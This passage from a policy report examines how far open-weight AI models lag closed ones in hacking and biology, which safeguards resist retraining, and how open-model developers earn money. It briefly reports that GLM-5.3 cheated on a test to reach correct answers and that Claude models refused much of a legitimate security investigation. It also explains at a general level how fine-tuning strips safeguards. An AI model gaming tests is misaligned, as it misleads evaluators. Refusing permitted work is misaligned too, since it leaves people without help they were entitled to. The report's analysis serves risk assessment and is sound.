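Part of the difference comes from the skill measured. Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months between January and May 2026, two or three months shorter than its figure for hacking. The kind of task matters within hacking too. AISI's figure of four months comes from the short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less trust in the longer figure because it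 has fewer networks than tasks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a working exploit.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the calculation. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. A study done just after a major open release will make open models look closer than one done just before.

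Researchers also have to choose which closed models to count. Raschka counts only those the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting unreleased models would give a longer lag. The public date is often more useful to a defender worried about criminals, but a government that wants to know how long a dangerous ability has existed would want the private date, which only the companies know.

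Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI security company Irregular found the model sometimes broke the rules of a test to get correct answers, though in separate tests it succeeded at attacks with several stages.

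It is not clear that open models are catching up overall. The lag AISI found in hacking, four to seven months, is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. A policymaker could reasonably plan for a lag of three to seven months, and should expect a shorter one just after a strong open model is released.

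### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders some time to use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations from April, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months after the programme began.

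Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the useful time is shorter than the lag. A published fix can even help attackers until users install the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

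Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the wait by shipping its updates sooner. Many organisations have a harder problem, such as a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year. It could remain exposed throughout the lag and after it, no matter how quickly others find and fix the flaws.

Defenders also need access to the closed model. Anthropic chose who joined Project Glasswing, and the US order in June then cut off foreign users of Mythos 5, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. A lag of a few months helps defenders much less if they spend part of it without access.

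In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare newsletter, took this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Uren agreed with them because open models had come so close to the best closed ones.

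### Worst-case tests

Anyone can retrain an open model, so tests of the published version may miss what an attacker could train it to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst case by training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks and then testing it.

Zhang describes some of OpenAI's biology findings. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available, and went ahead. On this test, the release added little to what other open models could do. But when those models are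 already close to expert level, the improvement over the latest rival is a poor measure of the total risk.

Open models have improved so much since then that these results are now mainly of historical interest. The newer tests cover stronger models but are less suited to finding the worst case. AISI made no special effort to raise the scores of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July, and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them. Its December test does set a limit on what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do, since neither that model nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest range. In biology, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI tested only hacking and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other skills, so its results cannot confirm that finding.

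### Does access help attackers or defenders more?

In an open letter published in July, Microsoft and others made a security case for open weights. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They added that public weights let more people find and repair weaknesses in both ordinary software and the models.

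Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. A defence would take years even in the best case, he argued, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

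Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so it would benefit if governments or customers came to see open ones as dangerous. Some people had accused it of wanting a ban for that reason, while US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. He conceded that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but argued that it would do little for security because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

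This denial is credible, since a company that wanted a ban would not normally publish an argument against it, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest. Amodei also asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He may be right about these measures, but Anthropic would gain from them commercially because they would hold back the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

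There is more evidence to argue over in hacking than in biology, and some of it supports the letter. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai was describing its own product, but even Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can benefit defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in, and used GLM-5.2 after Claude models had refused much of the work.

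On the other side, Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in. Defenders also need reliable AI tools for important systems, whereas an attacker can often fail and try again. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The Firefox experiment fits this view because the attacker only had to act before the update arrived.

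One objection to the letter is that defenders could get comparable models without a public release, through arrangements like Project Glasswing. This would help the organisations that a closed developer selects and keep the model from most attackers, but it would leave out many small software projects and foreign agencies. The security effect of a particular release therefore depends on which defenders and attackers gain access they didn't already have.

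GLM-5.3 was a first rough test of how releasing weights affects security, because Z.ai gave everyone an unusually capable hacking model with weak safeguards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing, more than a month after the release, that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of October, Lambert still largely held the earlier view but was "nervous about it", and expected the software industry to face an expensive period of repair rather than a collapse.

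Neither the quiet month nor the busy one is strong evidence of how releasing the weights affects security. Attackers may need time to learn a new tool, and their victims may not notice or report a break-in. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding old flaws faster, as the letter's signatories would hope, or that attackers found them first. Lambert adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

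Amodei offers an argument about biology but no measurements, and the letter does not discuss biology. The argument has some force because defence is slower in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. The claim about attackers is weaker. Near-expert scores on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting do not show that a beginner could make a weapon, since the beginner would also have to obtain materials, do the work by hand and avoid detection.

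Amodei wants tests before release to answer these questions. The most useful would be uplift trials, in which researchers give similar groups of people the same task but different tools. One group could use only a search engine, another a safeguarded closed model, and another an open model with its refusals removed. In biology, the task would be a harmless stand-in for dangerous work. If the open-model group did no better than the others, Amodei's worry would be much weaker for that model. If beginners did far better with the open model, publishing its weights would be hard to justify.

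Such a trial measures only the effect on attackers, though. To find out whether defenders gain more, researchers would also need to record how long software makers take to fix flaws after a major open release, how long users take to install the fixes, and how soon attacks begin. Investigators would have to identify the models used in real break-ins, which is difficult when attackers run them privately. Much of this information could be collected for hacking after each release, but real-world evidence about a pandemic weapon would come only after an attack, so governments will have to decide using trials and indirect evidence.

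## Can a model be made safe enough to release openly?

A developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, so it has to protect the model through how it trains, tests and releases it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up best so far, at least for specialised biology, but it has done much less against hacking. No known method stops a skilled attacker with enough data and computing power from training a dangerous ability back into a model.

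### Filtering the training data

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Developers later train it to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves that knowledge in the weights. If they remove dangerous documents before pretraining, an attacker can recover much less.

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps (rounds of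 adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. Protections added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth of that. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tasks.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Any loss of capability is probably in neighbouring subjects. For instance, a model that has read little virology would be less useful to a vaccine researcher.

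Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so ten thousand steps may be only a small obstacle. The attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough suitable text, and nobody knows how hard that is. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a textbook or paper containing the answer, it answered questions about biological threats effectively. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool.

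Other results are mixed. A team at Anthropic also reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks by filtering, but OpenAI found that the filtering it tried on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that filtering works when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but does not seem to work for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a failure came from the method or from a weak filter.

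Casper and O'Brien are partly judging their own work here. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but it relies in part on the same experiments. The models in those experiments were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. Larger models may learn more from whatever the filters miss, in which case they would need stricter filters.

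### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it out with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by training Kimi K3 much further. The model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

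The company then tested models on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. Each model got the program, its source code and a short hint. It passed if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

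| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data left in | 90.5% |

The score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro if the security data had been left in. Filtering cut that gain by about a sixth, or 9.5 points, to 47.7. It is unclear from these scores where the remaining gain came from. K3 may already have had much of the relevant knowledge, since the cuts Maier describes applied to later stages of training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the start. General practice at reading code and finishing long tasks probably also makes a model better at hacking.

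When a developer's models are improving quickly, filtering can lower each new model's score without stopping scores from rising between generations. K3.1 Pro is much better at this test than the model it replaced, even with the filtering. To hold hacking ability steady, Moonshot would have to filter more with each generation, and at some point it would be removing material that the model needs for ordinary programming.

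The 9.5 points may still matter, because the model failed 19 tasks in every 100 with the cuts and would have failed about 10 without them. The cuts also took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so on this test the release gave attackers little that they couldn't already get. But in AISI's network tests, K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that the release did give attackers something new.

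Moonshot designed and ran its own test, but K3's low starting point is plausible. British and US government testers examined K3 in July. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

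K3.1 Pro still performs well at coding after the filtering. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But measuring how much the filtering affected its coding would require the score of the version trained with the security data left in. The filtering may also have made the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills as attackers to look for flaws in their own software.

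AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so Moonshot's limit rises whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking. The rule keeps open models behind closed ones, but it sets no level of hacking ability that is too dangerous to publish.

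### Training for tamper resistance

A developer can also try to make the finished model hard to retrain. One approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks make less progress. Another is unlearning, or training the model to lose a particular body of knowledge. Ideally, restoring that knowledge would take almost as much work as training a new model.

Current methods fall far short of making a model safe enough to release openly. Their designers often report that a protected model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Designers often train a defence against only a narrow class of attacks, but a real attacker can try others. Unlearning also seems to hide knowledge more than remove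 it, which would explain why a little further training brings it back.

Safeguards that resist removal for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A company that used one would be selling a worse product, and a skilled attacker could probably still remove the protection. Some researchers have instead tried training models on false information about dangerous procedures, but the effect doesn't carry over reliably to new situations and can disrupt the model's knowledge of related subjects.

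Weak tamper resistance might still seem useful against people with little skill. But those people don't have to do the work themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such versions, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

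### Keeping risky skills in separable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams a developer would gladly help. Modular training is meant to avoid this by confining risky skills to a removable part of the model. For example, the training software could let documents about dangerous pathogens change only a reserved group of weights. The developer would delete those weights from the public version and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service. Doing the same with filtering would require training two models.

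Anthropic and AE Studio, a software firm that also does AI safety research, have recently worked on modular training. In the July statement on open models, Anthropic's chief executive called this work a promising way to make open models safer but gave no results. Tse and colleagues mention research on separating selected abilities during pretraining so that a developer can withhold them, and report that it has so far worked only at small scale.

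The method depends on the risky skill staying in its own part of the model. That seems more likely for knowledge of particular pathogens than for hacking, which draws on general programming. If the public weights also learned the skill, deleting the module would leave much of it behind, as filtering did in K3.1 Pro. To test the method, researchers would need to build a large modular model, remove the module and then try hard to train the skill back in. If the skill returned after little training, removing the module would offer little protection.

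### Testing a deliberately modified model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model on dangerous tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. This kind of test takes expert time and computing power but does not change what the published model can do.

The test can still miss the worst case. Attackers may have better data than the testers, or modify the model in ways the testers did not try. For instance, they can merge it with another model as well as retrain it. Testing every combination is impractical. The problem may be greatest for the largest models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

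Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release. OpenAI had delayed that release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Petropoulos and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar ability and no comparable evaluations. Both companies may have run tests privately. Still, thorough testing adds expense and delay that a developer's rivals can avoid. The developer also decides for itself whether its results are good enough, and OpenAI did not need any outside body to agree with its decision.

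### Releasing in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to retrain a model or cancel its release before publishing the weights. According to Z.ai's account of the GLM-5.3 release, as retold by Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened its API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

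Staging leaves the model's capability intact, and its main drawback is delay. It is most useful for finding mistakes and giving defenders a head start. It does less to reveal malicious use, because an attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for them. It also doesn't make the model safer unless the developer acts on what it learns. GLM-5.3 went through all these stages, and researchers still used it to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

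A developer could publish most of a model's weights and keep some layers on its own servers. Every request would then need the developer's servers, and sending data back and forth would slow the model down. Attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden parts in experiments with small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is with large ones. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on requests it has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and leading models have a trillion or more. Even if these schemes worked, users would lose the main benefit of open weights, which is that the developer can't cut them off.

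### Tracing modified copies

After release, a developer or investigator may want to know whether a model came from a particular set of weights. They can look for a watermark, an identifying pattern hidden in the weights or in how the model responds to certain inputs. They can also compare the weights of two models for signs of common ancestry. This could help an agency that has restricted DeepSeek's models, for example, to recognise one that someone has fine-tuned and renamed.

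Tracing can't prevent an attack, and it works least well against people who don't want to be found. Watermarks can become undetectable after routine changes such as compression or fine-tuning, and even stronger ones fail when several changes are combined. Comparing the weights of two models takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on distilled models, which don't inherit the teacher's weights.

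A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model, for example that it left out certain dangerous data. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would show this without revealing the data, but they take far too much computing power for a large model. A buyer who wants to know whether Moonshot removed the security data therefore has to trust Moonshot or test the model's behaviour.

### Sixteen open problems

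Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems with these protections, though the list has no separate heading for modular training. They also checked which protections developers mentioned in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. The table combines the list with the results of that check.

| Protection | What researchers still need to find out | Developers that mention it, out of 10 |
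|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Which harms it works for; how to extend it to more languages, to images and to larger models; which training data produce which abilities | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous information it looks up | 0 |
| Tests after modification | What a standard test should contain; which modifications show the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models | 1 |
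| Staged release | Whether attackers can rebuild hidden layers; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical | 0 |
| Tracing | How to make watermarks last; how to trace ancestry across millions of models; whether proofs of training can work at scale | 0 |

The counts date from October 2025, and a developer may use a protection without writing about it. Z.ai and Moonshot have both described staged releases since then. Some of the six that mention data filtering give it only a sentence or two, and some describe safety training after pretraining, which attackers can undo more easily. Casper and colleagues partly blame weak incentives, because a company that develops a better safeguard bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to the public.

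### The November 2026 framework

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to help developers decide whether a model is safe enough to publish. It applies only to open models close to the frontier. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control over AI, because the two organizations found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

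Under the framework, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. The developer then judges whether society could withstand the resulting harm. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, and it takes its definitions of unacceptable outcomes from an earlier document on AI models in general. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one, because the developer can't restrict users after release. Finally, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

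| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Releases in stages, or limits access to approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

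The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because its limits on access end when the developer publishes the weights. From then on, the model has to meet the green standard, which assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. A yellow model can meet that standard if the developer removes the dangerous ability, or if society becomes better protected, for example because software makers have fixed the flaws the model can find. If neither happens during a staged release, the release only postpones the risk.

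The framework's threshold also depends on the resilience of the society that receives the model, which is difficult to judge for an open model because it can be downloaded almost everywhere at once. A cautious developer would have to plan for the organisations that are slowest to install updates.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel. They describe the stages but give no test results for a version without safeguards, although their framework treats such tests as necessary. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework, was well placed to supply the results. The model belonged in the green zone only if its ability to build exploits was acceptable without any safeguards, and the framework leaves that judgement to Z.ai.

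## How can a company earn money from a model it gives away?

Training, careful testing and staged releases all cost money, and a developer that publishes its weights has to earn that money from a product that other companies can also sell. Most such developers sell hosted access to their own models. This business is growing very fast, but the two Chinese developers discussed below, both listed in Hong Kong, each spent more than twice their revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. Investors cover the difference. Other companies can afford to publish weights because they make their money from other products, such as chips or cloud computing.

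### Training costs and token prices

A closed developer pays to train a model once, then gradually recovers that money by charging more for each token than the token costs to produce. Publishing the weights makes this harder because rival hosts can sell the same model without having paid to train it, so they can profit at prices barely above the cost of running it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If the developer is the only seller and charges $2 per million tokens, it earns back the training cost after selling 100 trillion tokens. If rival hosts push the price down to $1.20, the developer makes only $0.20 per million tokens and must sell 500 trillion. It will also lose customers to those hosts. If it keeps 30% of the traffic, the whole market has to use about 1,670 trillion tokens before the developer breaks even,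 almost 17 times as many as when it was the only seller.

Open weights enlarge the market because lower prices attract new users. But the developer can't wait long for that growth, because a better open model may appear within months, and customers who can easily switch hosts can often switch models too. The $100 million figure also excludes the cost of failed experiments and of training the next model.

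Competition may be milder in practice than in the example. The nine companies that offered GLM-5.2 in June owed Z.ai nothing under the MIT licence, yet almost all charged the same price. The developers' accounts are better evidence of how much they keep.

### Selling hosted access

Z.ai lets anyone host its main models but still earns most of its revenue by hosting them itself. According to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, and 86.5% of that came from its API and related services. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) attributes much of the growth to coding, which uses many tokens.

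MiniMax earned $117 million in revenue in the same period (MiniMax, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026). About 63% came from its API and business services and the rest from its own apps, such as Hailuo AI (卜, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). The table compares the two companies, with Z.ai's figures converted to dollars at the rate in Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. MiniMax's August figure comes from 刘's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

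| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Annualised revenue in August | $1.6 billion | Over $800 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. In the invented example, it is 50% when the developer is the only seller and about 17% once rivals have pushed the price down. Z.ai's API business had a gross margin of 24.6%, so both companies look much more like the developer with rivals. Open weights may not be the main reason. TMTPost's *免费的代价* describes a price war in China that cut the price of a million tokens from several yuan to a fraction of a yuan, and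 a closed developer would have faced that too.

The annualised figures look much better than the half-year ones. Z.ai's is its August revenue multiplied by 12, which implies revenue of about $133 million that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. At that monthly revenue and the same API margin, six months of gross profit would cover about 62% of what Z.ai spent on research in the first half. The same calculation for MiniMax gives about 24%. Z.ai could plausibly break even after another year of fast growth if its research budget stopped growing, but so far the budget has kept growing. Huxiu calculates that Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million.

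News reports can make the losses look smaller than they are. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* is correct that Z.ai's net loss narrowed. But its adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, grew from 1.75 billion yuan to 1.96 billion. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how large the adjustment can be, with a loss of $1.87 billion for that year but an adjusted loss of $251 million, on revenue of $79 million. By the adjusted measure, MiniMax lost more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

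Customers buy from Z.ai even though other hosts offer the same model, partly because the developer can sell a model before anyone else has the weights and can promote its own service. On 20 August, TMTPost reports, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name and became the most-used model there on its first day. Six days later Z.ai revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights under the MIT licence. By then more than 500,000 people had tried it at Z.ai's expense. Z.ai is betting that many of them will get used to its platform and stay.

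A developer can also try to run its models more cheaply than anyone else. MiniMax's founder said in August that M3.1 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, and that the company would use the savings to lower prices. If MiniMax publishes M3.1's weights, though, rival hosts will also get any savings that come from the model's design, and MiniMax can keep to itself only those that come from how it runs its own machines.

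### Charging the other hosts

Moonshot decided to let rivals host its model and charge them for it. Its earlier licences only required large users to display the model's name. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page also requires hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates together earn more than $20 million over twelve months. That total includes revenue unrelated to hosting, so a big company with a tiny hosting business has to negotiate too. Companies that use the model internally or build it into a specific feature of their own product are exempt.

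Crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a fixed fee. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. The talks were at an early stage in late August. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot had already made similar agreements with smaller platforms.

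In the invented example, Moonshot's 30% share would let the developer recover its training cost once the whole market has used about 174 trillion tokens, instead of 1,670 trillion. This assumes that rival hosts pass the charge on in full, and that the developer matches their price and still has 30% of the traffic. To keep $1.20 per million tokens after paying the 30%, rivals have to charge about $1.71. The developer then gets 51 cents per million tokens from rivals' sales and 71 cents from its own. Customers pay about 43% more than they would without the charge, but still less than the $2 a single seller would charge.

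Actual prices don't show whether Moonshot's licence has had this effect. When K3's weights came out in July, Willison found seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* gives Moonshot's own price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and says hosts such as Together AI charge about the same. It found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices. Hosts of GLM-5.2 also charged nearly identical prices, even though they had no licence fee to pass on.

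Large cloud companies are harder to charge than small hosts. A small host sells tokens, so both sides can see what K3 earned. Microsoft might include K3 in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars that also covers storage and other models, with a discount on the total. Microsoft and Moonshot would then have to agree on how much of that money came from K3. Moonshot would also want to check the usage figures, but Microsoft has to protect its customers' data. TMTPost reports that the talks had stalled on these points.

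Charging also exposes Moonshot to political risk. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that a US host could previously download a Kimi model without dealing with Moonshot at all. A contract and regular payments give the US government a transaction that it can more easily restrict. (The EU also treats paid models differently from free ones, as a later section explains.)

A developer can instead earn money by selling access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with K3 for eleven days. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was taking in money at a rate of $300 million a year in June, which would come to about $9 million in eleven days, before costs. Moonshot probably earned more than that, because demand for K3 was so high that it had to stop taking new subscriptions. Still, such a short delay is unlikely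 to pay for training a leading model.

A longer delay before releasing the weights would earn the company more money, but it would also make the weights less useful once released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December. If Moonshot had held back the weights for three months, people who wanted to run the model themselves would have been nearly six months behind the best closed model.

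### Support, private deployment and custom models

Some customers will pay a developer to install and adapt a model on their own machines. This work brought in 84.8% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 13.5% a year later, and sales from it fell by about a fifth. The change also lowered the company's gross margin from 50% to 26.4%, because installing models was more profitable than selling tokens. But each installation takes staff time, so the business can't grow nearly as fast as an API.

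The French company Mistral also sells private deployment and support, and governments that want to avoid both American and Chinese suppliers are obvious customers. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Six are national models built at least partly on Mistral's, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. But the index had listed no new ones since February 2025, despite a year of European enthusiasm for AI sovereignty. Mistral has done better selling cloud services to governments, and it has agreed to develop models for Morocco in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

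These counts are a poor guide to Mistral's income. A government that downloads the weights and fine-tunes them may never pay Mistral anything, while one large cloud contract could be worth more than several national models. Mistral also competes for support work with consultancies that can download the same weights. Its advantage over them is that it trained the model and can offer to train another.

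HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, commissioned MiniMax to build an Arabic model called humain-m3, which came out in September. According to TMTPost, MiniMax trained its M3 model further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN could have downloaded M3 and tried this itself, but it paid for MiniMax's skills and computing work, which don't come with the weights.

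### Selling chips and cloud services

A company can also give away a model to sell something people need to use it. Nvidia benefits when a host buys its chips, whoever made the model. It offers Kimi K3, which it says it neither owns nor developed, on its own trial service.

If a chipmaker keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar of sales, a $100 million model pays for itself once it leads to $200 million in additional sales. Competition between hosts hurts Z.ai, but it would help a chipmaker because cheaper tokens lead to more use and more demand for chips.

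The effect could be weaker if customers would have bought the chips anyway to run another model. Open models can also help rival chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware to published weights without permission. Z.ai ran the whole Ox Alpha trial on Chinese chips, and MiniMax is adapting M3 to them. Nvidia therefore has a reason to publish its own Nemotron models and make sure they run well on Nvidia hardware, rather than rely on Chinese developers to keep choosing its chips.

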